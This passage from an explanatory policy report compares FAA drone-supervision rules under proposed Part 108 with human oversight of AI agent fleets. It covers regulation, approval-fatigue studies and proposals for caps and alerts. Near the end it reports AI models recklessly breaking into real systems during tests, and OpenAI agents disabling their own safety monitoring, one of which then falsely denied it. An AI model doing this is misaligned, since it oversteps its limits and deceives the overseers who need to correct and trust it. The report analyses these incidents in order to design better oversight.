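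3/150 = 0.02 per flight hour, or one failure per 50 flight hours.

At one failure per 50 flight hours, a coordinator with 20 drones would face a failure every two and a half hours. EASA's 3,000 failure-free hours support an upper limit on the failure rate that is twenty times lower, which for the same coordinator means one failure every 50 hours. An American drone's real failure rate could be far lower than one per 50 flight hours, and the industry standards that manufacturers have to meet may require more evidence. Still, a manufacturer that had flown only the 150 hours would have little basis for putting 1:20 in its instructions.

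Manufacturers would also have a commercial reason to set a high limit, because it makes their drones cheaper to operate. Wing, Zipline and Amazon build the drones they fly, so they would save on wages themselves by setting a higher limit. The FAA would have some control over this, because a manufacturer needs the FAA to accept its declaration that the aircraft complies with the rule, and must give the agency unrestricted access to its facilities and data.

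### Buttons instead of joysticks

Part 108 would also limit how a coordinator could intervene when a drone is in trouble. Under a requirement called simplified user interaction, the controls couldn't include a stick, throttle, rudder pedals or the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for what the FAA calls "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". For example, the coordinator could command a drone to climb, but software would control how it did so.

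The FAA's reason is that the rule is for aircraft controlled by systems, not by people. It argues that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention for safe flight. According to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper, industry groups and many operators objected that this would remove the human backstop and ground existing operations in which skilled pilots fly the aircraft directly. In *Part 108*, a list of suggested comments, the training company Drone U asks the FAA to keep a manual override for degraded conditions.

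The FAA has the better argument when a coordinator has many drones. Steering one drone by hand would leave the others unwatched, and someone who hardly ever flies by hand is unlikely to do it well in an emergency. The coordinator may also have no time to take over, as in Amazon's test crashes in Oregon.

The objectors are right that high-level commands can fail along with the software that carries them out. If a drone's altitude estimate is wrong, an order to descend to 50 feet could make things worse. A joystick might help if the pilot had a clear camera view, but it would also depend on a working radio link and on whatever flight software was still running. An independent flight termination system would be a better backup for a large fleet, because it doesn't need a skilled pilot or the faulty software.

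Manual control is much more useful with a single drone. An inspector flying under a bridge, where GPS reception is poor, can give the drone full attention and may have years of practice. A counter-proposal published by DroneXL (2025) would allow manual control by keeping a remote pilot in command for simple, low-risk flights beyond visual line of sight. These flights wouldn't need a supervisor, a coordinator or a newly accepted aircraft. The FAA could adopt something similar without allowing manual control for anyone supervising fifty drones.

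### Why not license the coordinator?

The FAA argues that pilot certification doesn't suit these operations because the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking. It points out that the Part 107 certificate requires a knowledge test but no test of flying skill. The FAA thinks the knowledge test makes sense for individuals who might otherwise not know the rules. Under Part 108, the company would have to make sure its staff know them.

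Some in the industry agree. Drone U favours authorising organisations over certifying each pilot. Duquette, in *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, wants more accountability for anyone entrusted with operational decisions and criticises the proposal's ambiguous wording.

Duquette used to be a licensed aircraft dispatcher, a job that is a good counterexample to the FAA's argument. Airline dispatchers work on the ground, planning flights and following several at once, and never touch the controls. The FAA still requires them to hold a certificate, and makes them jointly responsible with the captain for planning a flight and deciding whether it should leave. So a person can need a licence because of the decisions they make, even if a machine or somebody else does the flying.

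A licence can also protect its holder. A dispatcher who refuses to release an unsafe flight can tell the airline that releasing it would put their licence at risk. A coordinator told to take on ten more drones would have no licence to cite, and would have to rely on the company's procedures or the general rule against assigning too many.

### What happens to the waivers?

The proposal would stop the FAA from issuing new Part 107 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight. Industry associations complained that it gave companies with existing waivers no clear way to move to Part 108, according to DLA Piper. They asked for a streamlined process that gives credit for a good safety record.

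Nilsson expects the current waivers and exemptions to remain valid for a transition period that the FAA will set, after which all flights beyond visual line of sight would have to comply with Part 108. Wing's waiver for a hundred drones runs until September 2029, and it isn't clear whether the FAA would let it run until then or end it early.

The FAA separates the two rules because Part 107 depends on the pilot's knowledge and mostly covers drones that people fly by hand, while Part 108 depends on the aircraft's automation. That is a reasonable argument against accepting a Part 107 certificate as proof that someone can do the coordinator's job, but a weak one against counting the flight record of a company such as Percepto, whose waiver already allows 30 automated drones per pilot. Those flights are much closer to the work Part 108 describes than to flying a drone by hand, and they are some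 of the only evidence from real operations about how many drones one person can supervise.

Many commenters also said that the proposal suits large, well-funded operators better than those that fly beyond visual line of sight today. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and others said that requiring the FAA to approve every area of operation "effectively becomes another waiver system". They wanted objective criteria that companies could check for themselves. Others objected that the proposal measures risk by population density even at a fenced-off mine or building site, where the company controls who is under the drones.

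The FAA will have to respond to the significant objections when it issues the final rule. The Federal Register entry (FAA, 2025) shows more than a million comments, but other counts are about 3,100, probably because the larger figure includes copies of form letters.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

NASA's work on automated flight separates authority (the power to make a decision and carry it out), responsibility (the duty to get a task done) and accountability (having to answer for the result). A pilot in a cockpit normally has all three.

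Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command has authority, responsibility and accountability. Part 108 would split them up. The software would have most of the authority over how a drone moves, and the coordinator would be responsible for noticing problems and stepping in. The company would be accountable to the FAA because, as Nilsson notes, the proposal moves responsibility for safety from the individual remote pilot in command to the organisation.

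Airlines divide authority among captains, dispatchers and mechanics, so dividing it isn't necessarily a problem. It becomes one when someone has to answer for a result they had no authority to change. A coordinator who can't refuse extra drones, pause departures or ground a faulty model is in that position, even if the job description makes them responsible for safety.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a partly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

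One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height suddenly had to. They made serious mistakes, which got more public attention than the design that had left them out of practice and then required them to take over in an emergency.

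A person supervising an automated vehicle can be prosecuted if it kills someone. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but according to the NTSB she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

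Vasquez was partly to blame, but Elish's idea can still apply when the operator is at fault. Punishing one inattentive operator does little to fix a job that makes inattention likely. Drone supervision seems to have the same weakness, judging by how slowly some of Wing's pilots reacted to bad weather in the Oregon State study.

### Does it help to make the company answer?

Moving the legal duties to the company should help, because the company chooses the software, the staffing and the number of drones per person. If the FAA penalises the company for an accident, the company has a reason to change those choices. The FAA also can't penalise a coordinator by revoking a certificate if the coordinator doesn't have one.

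The wording of the limit on drones per coordinator could determine who is at fault when a coordinator is overloaded. Section 107.35 forbids a person to be the pilot of more than one drone at a time, so an overloaded pilot personally breaks the rule. Nilsson paraphrases the proposed replacement in two ways. In one, a company must not assign too many drones to a coordinator, so the company commits the violation. In the other, no coordinator may manage more drones than they can safely handle, which could again put the overloaded person in violation. The first version would be better, since the coordinator may not know that the number is too high until several drones need help at once.

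The coordinator could still be blamed in other ways. The coordinator has a duty to step in "if necessary", and a failure to do so is easy to judge harshly after a crash, when everybody knows which of the forty drones needed attention. The company could fire the coordinator and present the accident as one person's mistake. The FAA's rule also wouldn't prevent a state prosecutor from bringing charges, as happened in Tempe.

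The operations supervisor may be even more exposed. In its explanation of the proposal, quoted by DroneXL, the FAA says this person would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. The FAA uses almost the same words for a pilot in command, who has one aircraft, but a supervisor might have several hundred, flown by dozens of coordinators using another company's software.

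That could work if the supervisor really can stop flights, hire more coordinators or reject a software update. If a company gives the title to a middle manager with no budget, the blame only moves up one level, to someone who still can't fix the problem. Part 5 helps guard against this by requiring an accountable executive who controls the money and the staff. But companies with permits don't need an SMS, so they might not have such an executive.

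A small operator could also be blamed for its manufacturer's mistake. Suppose the operating instructions allow a ratio of 1:20, the operator follows them, and a coordinator supervising 18 drones can't cope with a fault that the manufacturer never tested at that number. The operator is accountable for the flight but had no practical way to check the limit, so the FAA would need to ask how the manufacturer arrived at 1:20 as well as whether the operator stayed within it.

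### How would the FAA check?

Because the rule would set fewer conditions in advance, the FAA would depend more on what it learns afterwards. According to its fact sheet, companies would have to record the date, time, duration and path of every flight, and the names of the staff assigned to it. They would also keep records of mechanical problems, maintenance and training.

An inspector could use these records to work out the supervision ratio at any moment. If the same coordinator's name is on 30 flights that were all in the air at 10:15, the ratio then was one person to 30 drones. This works only if the company also records handovers. Otherwise, if coordinators hand drones to each other during a flight, the inspector might see only the name of whoever was responsible at take-off.

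Companies would have to report some events without waiting for an inspector to ask. These include unplanned or precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area, and any operation that causes more than $500 in property damage. They would also have to report security breaches that cause loss of control, and failures of the automated data services that help keep drones apart.

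This is a big improvement on Part 107, which requires a report only after a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. Companies would also report the total flight hours of each drone, so the FAA could calculate failure rates. If drones of one model flew a total of 50,000 hours in a year and had 100 unplanned landings, the rate would be one per 500 flight hours. A coordinator supervising 25 of them in flight at once would see an unplanned landing about every 20 hours. The FAA could compare the failure rate with what the manufacturer assumed when it set the ratio.

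The fact sheet's list doesn't include the number of drones each coordinator was watching, how many alerts they received or how long they took to respond. A coordinator could miss an alert for five minutes, and if the drone still landed safely where it was supposed to, the company might have nothing to report. The FAA would learn how often drones fail but not how often coordinators fall behind, unless it looked for this during an inspection or the company's SMS picked it up.

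For a violation, the FAA can already fine a drone operator up to $75,000 and suspend or revoke the certificates it issues. A company can appeal to the NTSB and normally keeps its certificate during the appeal unless the FAA declares an emergency. The FAA can cancel a waiver such as Flytrex's at any time, so a certificate would give companies more protection than they have now.

Grounding a whole company is also a drastic response to finding that its coordinators have five drones too many, and the FAA might hesitate to ground a service that thousands of people use every day. An order to assign fewer drones to each coordinator until the company produces better evidence would be easier to justify, and an inspector could check compliance in the next day's flight records.

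## What human oversight do today's rules require for AI agents?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main guidance from Singapore and the United States limits how many AI agents one person may supervise. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts on other systems to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. From December 2027, EU law will require a competent person to oversee AI used for certain high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, but the company using the AI will decide how many agents that person oversees.

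### A thousand agents at work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by its AI model, Claude. According to Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents worked on it for 11 days with direction from a researcher. That direction seems to have been light. Anthropic's paper on the project reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics.

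Anthropic then repeated the task with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They finished in 28.7 hours. (They had a head start, because Anthropic gave them 47 results from the first project.)

Software did most of the supervising. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

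People couldn't have done this by reading the output. The first project produced roughly 6 billion tokens, the word fragments AI models write in, and the second produced about 2 billion. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, the second project's output would take 100,000 hours to read. About 3,500 people would have had to read non-stop to keep up with it.

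Mathematics is unusually safe to give to a thousand agents because a computer can check every step of the finished proof. Few companies can check an agent's sales emails or refunds that way. Coordination also gets much harder when agents depend on each other's work, according to Anthropic, which has tested this by having groups of agents build online games.

Smaller teams of agents also work without much supervision. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program "without active human intervention". In offices, Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a move from one person working with one agent to teams of people who set the strategy while Claude does the work. This arrangement is close to an m:N operation and raises the same question of who is responsible for each agent.

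### How closely people watch their agents

The best data on everyday supervision comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, its default settings required users to approve each command or file change, though they could switch this off.

Many people let AI agents work without approving each action, especially after some practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

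Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble, the way Wing's and Flytrex's pilots do. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that anyone was watching for danger. People interrupted most often to supply missing information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some just wanted to do the next step themselves.

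Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This helps a supervisor with many agents if the agents stop when they need help, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way, which is probably too high because the method sometimes found human involvement where there was none. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). So oversight seems to decrease as tasks get harder, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

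### What the EU will ask of an overseer

The AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's part is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the amended text. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

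- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state"

Stopping an agent safely is harder than it sounds, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave them in a worse state than before. The designer has to work out what a safe stop would be for each kind of task.

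The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

Suppose a recruitment company has 200 agents screening job applications and assigns one trained person to oversee them. Article 26 leaves the company free to organise its own staff, so this ratio isn't a violation in itself. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee 200 agents or that the person lacks the necessary support, but it would have to prove this from the details of the work. An FAA inspector can find a violation by counting the drones.

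Article 14 specifies a number of people only for AI that identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. This sets a minimum number of people per decision but doesn't limit how many agents one person can oversee.

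The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies update their agents so often that many would probably lose the exemption, although it isn't clear which updates count as significant.

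### Does the Act cover a general-purpose agent?

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models are broad enough to include them. Developers of the most capable models already have to manage risks from the models' autonomy. But the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only if an agent counts as high-risk, which depends mainly on its intended purpose. An agent sold for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk, but one sold only for writing software generally wouldn't.

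An agent that can do both is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, and the final version could be more lenient.

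A deployer can also become a provider without knowing it. If a company, such as a small recruitment firm, takes a general-purpose agent that isn't high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose, the company may take on the provider's duties, including designing the system for effective oversight.

Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft, several AI systems whose outputs feed into one decision count as a single system. If 50 agents gather information on applicants and another ranks them, all 51 count as one AI system. This stops a company from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk job into harmless-looking pieces. But it also means that the legal description leaves out the number of agents, much as SORA's main calculation leaves out the number of drones.

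### Singapore, NIST and California

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary, but gives more practical advice about agents than the AI Act does. It recommends limiting what each agent can access and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also suggests alerts for suspicious behaviour, including unauthorised access attempts. It advises companies to train their overseers to recognise common failures and to check regularly that the oversight still works. These checks are valuable because a company could follow all the other recommendations and still have an overseer who approves everything.

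In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work focuses on security, on making agents from different companies work together, and on how an agent proves its identity and permissions. Identity matters for supervision because nobody can hold the right person responsible for an agent without knowing whose it is, but identity standards don't determine how many agents that person can manage.

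California comes closer to defining adequate supervision. Its privacy regulations cover automated systems that replace human judgement in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. The rules for these systems don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Just clicking "approve" on a list of rejected tenants shouldn't qualify. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply for systems they already use.

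The EU's draft guidelines don't give companies this incentive. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classed as high-risk under the draft. A company therefore can't avoid the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by adding a person to the process, and human oversight is itself one of those requirements.

California's legislature also passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

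| Rules | Status | Maximum agents per person | Alerts to the supervisor | Fleet cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | The overseer must be able to detect anomalies, but the Act lists no specific alerts | None |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | None | Recommended | None |
| NIST's initiative | Standards in development | None | No duty | None |
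| California's privacy regulations | Binding, with a January 2027 deadline for existing uses | None | None | None |

### Do people catch dangerous actions?

Supervisors who approve actions one at a time may hardly be checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

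People rejected dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. People's rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The published figures also show how much the two checks would have caught together:

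| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. A person who saw only a few unusual requests might do better, because the tiring part of the job would be gone, but the study didn't test that arrangement.

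Anthropic has a commercial reason to show that its customers can leave Claude running. The testers were working in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the people who chose each mode may have differed in other ways, but it is consistent with the experiment's result.

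People push back more often when the decision is bigger. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections were probably about taste or technical approach, not danger, but they suggest that people read a plan before deciding.

Asking for approval less often also makes the supervisor's workload manageable. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its customer data were irreversible, such as sending an email. Suppose one person supervises 100 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and needs 30 seconds to approve an action. Approving all 6,000 actions would take 50 hours of work every hour, while approving only the 48 irreversible ones would take 24 minutes. This works only if the software can recognise an irreversible action before the agent takes it. The share of irreversible actions could also be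 much higher for agents that handle payments or customer emails.

Automation bias can affect experts as well. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%, so even they would have been poor protection against a faulty system.

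The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of discriminatory AI with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it.

### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

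In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they mostly gave people tasks that the evidence suggests they can't do. He argues that these policies also do harm, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong. In his view, requiring oversight therefore makes it easier to adopt systems that nobody should be using.

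Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public could then review the agency's proposal and reject it.

Johann Laux, who also studies AI regulation, accepts much of the criticism but thinks better institutions can make oversight work. He proposes distrusting the overseers too, for example by having other people check their decisions and by paying attention to their incentives. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can be effective if the person has enough power over the system, understands what it is doing, has enough self-control and wants to do the job properly. The testers in Anthropic's study had the power to stop the command, but after 50 requests they may not have been attentive enough to meet that standard.

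Both replies would also reject a policy that just puts a person in front of a screen, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, likewise argues that this person needs a real role. Green's demand for evidence in advance seems the most useful part of the debate for AI agents, because a company can gather that evidence cheaply by inserting harmless fake problems and counting how many the supervisor catches with five agents, then with fifty.

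Anthropic argues from its own findings that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The approval data supports the case against requiring approval, but the proposed alternative needs just as much evidence, since someone who is free to intervene can still fail to notice anything wrong.

### When the supervisor's picture is wrong

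In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models ignored signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

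A person's approval might not have prevented this. Someone who believes a test is sealed off has little reason to reject an attack the test calls for. It would have been more useful to confirm, before starting, that the agents couldn't reach the outside world.

OpenAI described a different problem in October. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents in two cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" case of agents being too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

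A supervisor can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, or on a lack of alerts if the agents can change what reaches the supervisor's screen. The monitoring has to run where the agents can't alter it, and someone should get an alert when it stops. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor a high-risk system, but it doesn't explicitly require either safeguard.

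Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has questioned both companies about safety incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Articles 14 and 26 will probably play little part in them because they don't apply yet. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that reached the real world by mistake doesn't clearly belong to either category.

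## Which drone rules could work for fleets of AI agents?

Three drone rules should work for AI agents without much change: limits on what they can reach, a way to stop them that doesn't depend on their cooperation, and a named company that has to report incidents. Supervision ratios and fleet caps would probably fail if they counted agents, but could work if they counted the questions agents ask or the actions they take. Nobody has tested these rules on fleets of agents. Several authors have proposed borrowing from aviation, but any rule suggested here without an author's name is inferred from the drone rules, and so are the judgements about which rules would work.

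The drone rules rely on physical facts that don't hold for agents. Instruments can measure how close a drone came to a helicopter, but there is no equivalent measure of how close an agent's email came to misleading a customer. A company must buy each extra drone but can copy an agent in seconds, and the copies tend to make the same mistakes because they share one model. A delivery drone does one job, while an office agent might do almost anything a person can do at a computer. Agents may also recognise a test or interfere with their own monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did.

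| Drone rule | What it limits or measures | Closest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision ratio | Aircraft in flight per person | Minutes of attention that the agents need per hour |
| Fleet cap with tiered approval | Active aircraft per company | Total payments, messages or changes per hour |
| Required alerts | Lost links, geofence crossings and similar events | Refused access, overspending and silent monitoring |
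| Separation from other aircraft | Distance in feet | Outside systems that the agents may contact |
| Geofence and flight termination | Where a drone can go, and how it comes down | Permissions the agents can't change, and credentials that someone else can cancel |
| Isolation of failures | Effects of one drone's failure on the others | Staged updates, and checks that don't use the same model |
| Responsible company and reporting | Flight records, failures and damage | Agent IDs tied to a company, and reports of unauthorised actions |

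### Supervision ratios

Microsoft has suggested that organisations work out a "human-agent ratio" for each department, according to Creative Strategies' *Microsoft’s latest Work Trend Index and the Birth of the Frontier Firm*. The ratio might be 1:2 or 1:3 in human resources and 1:300 in supply chains. These numbers are illustrations, but they vary even more than the ratios in the FAA's waivers, presumably because some tasks need a person far more often than others.

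There is little data on how many AI agents one person can supervise. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for monitoring several coding agents at once. Participants ran an average of 3.25 agents at once with the tool, about one more than without it, but their sense of control showed no statistically significant improvement. Most had little experience running agents in parallel. The average reflects how many agents they chose to use for close work on code, which may be more or fewer than they could supervise safely.

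Suppose a company has 200 agents, and each stops once an hour with a question that takes a person four minutes to answer:

200 × 4 = 800 minutes of attention per hour

800/60 ≈ 13.3 people

That is more work than 13 people can do, even without a break. The company would need 20 people for them to be busy at most 70% of the time, the threshold Cummings and Mitchell cite.

Suppose the company improves the agents until each asks one question every 20 hours. The fleet then asks ten questions an hour, which together take 40 minutes to answer, so one person is enough. If the questions arrive at random, each waits about four minutes on average before the supervisor gets to it.

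Suppose one person supervises 200 AI agents and ordinarily spends 40 minutes an hour on their requests for help, at four minutes each. If someone changes the password to a database that all the agents use, all 200 ask for help at once. The supervisor then has 800 minutes of work, and the last agent waits more than 13 hours. A stricter ratio would only partly help. With one person for every 50 agents, the last agent in each group would still wait over three hours, and on ordinary days four people would share 40 minutes of work an hour.

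Unlike drones, many agents can wait for an answer. A half-written report is no more dangerous after 13 hours, but a drone's battery would run out long before then. The company could also group identical questions so that one answer serves all 200 agents. But an agent that stops halfway through transferring money or records may cause harm while it waits, so a ratio of 1:200 would be reasonable only if the agents can pause safely.

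It is also hard to say what counts as one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same hash of their model weights (a digital fingerprint), so the hash can't be used to tell them apart. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose IDs for agents, and note that people can split, copy or merge agents and that an ID system should work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Under a limit of 50 agents per person, a company could have one lead agent start 199 temporary helpers and claim to be running a single agent.

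In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a limit that avoids this problem. A company would register each agent, and software outside the agent would check its actions against machine-readable legal terms. The software would allow or refuse most actions and refer the difficult ones to a responsible person. The company would set a maximum rate of referrals for the whole fleet. If the agents exceeded it, the software would narrow what they may do, or stop them from making more copies, until the person had reviewed the backlog. Adding agents would therefore not increase the number of questions one person has to answer. Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested the system but plan simulations.

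A rule could combine this with the wording of the proposed Part 108 and bar companies from assigning anyone more agents than that person can supervise in normal and emergency conditions. Each company would have to state how many questions per hour it had assumed, and show that supervisors catch planted faults when questions arrive at that rate.

A company could get around such a rule by making its agents ask for help less often. If they never asked, one person could supervise an unlimited number of them. A drone that should have asked for help often crashes or lands in the wrong place, but an agent's mistake can go unnoticed in a spreadsheet for months. The company would therefore also have to check a random sample of the work that agents finished without asking. By the rule of three, finding no serious mistake in 300 randomly chosen tasks gives 95% confidence that fewer than one task in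 100 contains one.

This works only if the checker can recognise a mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers tend to rely on the agent's plan, the test results and a quick skim. Those shortcuts may be sensible for everyday work, but the sample needs a more careful check.

### Fleet caps and tiered approval

The proposed Part 108 would cap a delivery permit at 100 drones, which would limit the possible harm fairly well because each small drone can do only limited damage. A cap on the number of AI agents would be much less effective, because one agent with access to a payments system could do more harm than a thousand that prove theorems in a sealed-off environment.

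A cap on the fleet's total actions would make more sense. Suppose, for example, that 200 agents may each issue refunds of up to $500 and can process 60 an hour. Together they could pay out

200 × 60 × $500 = $6 million an hour.

If a fault made the agents approve every request and nobody noticed for 15 minutes, the company could lose $1.5 million without any agent exceeding its own limit. A cap of $50,000 an hour on the whole fleet would keep the loss to $50,000, however many copies of the agent the company had made. Blycha and colleagues also propose ceilings for a whole collection of agents, because limits on individual agents don't control the total.

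Regulators could then tie approval to these totals. A company below a certain threshold would only have to register its fleet, while one above it would need a safety management system and evidence that its supervision works.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a related idea, certificates that record how independently an agent can act. Auditors could use them to judge the risk of deploying it. But the paper also points out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval before it can make money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent. This is a serious weakness because people readily approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. A certificate would be more useful if it also listed what the agent can reach and how much it can spend.

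Deciding which companies would need approval is difficult. The AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* asks whether the AI market includes every company that develops AI for its own use, such as Walmart. The FAA avoids a similar problem by regulating flights, no matter who operates them. A financial regulator could likewise cap automated payments without deciding who counts as an AI company, and could probably do so sooner than a new agency could license AI agents in general.

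The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, raises the more basic objection that detailed rules written too early can impose costs that can't be recovered. It prefers to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while researchers gather evidence. It also argues that many federal rules, including the FAA's on pilot certification, don't fit AI because they assume a human operator.

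The history of drone ratios supports this objection, because the FAA has been granting exceptions to its one-drone limit since 2016. But the objection applies more to fixing the number of agents in law than to capping a fleet's hourly spending. A cap also limits how much harm a fleet can do, whereas existing law mostly applies after the harm. Companies could set their own caps first, so regulators could see what the limits cost before making any compulsory.

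### Required alerts

Software can reliably detect when a drone loses its link or crosses a geofence, because both events are clearly defined. Some problems with AI agents are just as clearly defined, such as trying to open a system without permission, exceeding a spending limit or starting unauthorised copies. Software can detect these without understanding what the agent is trying to do. An alert for misleading sales emails would be much less reliable, because whether an email is misleading is a matter of judgement.

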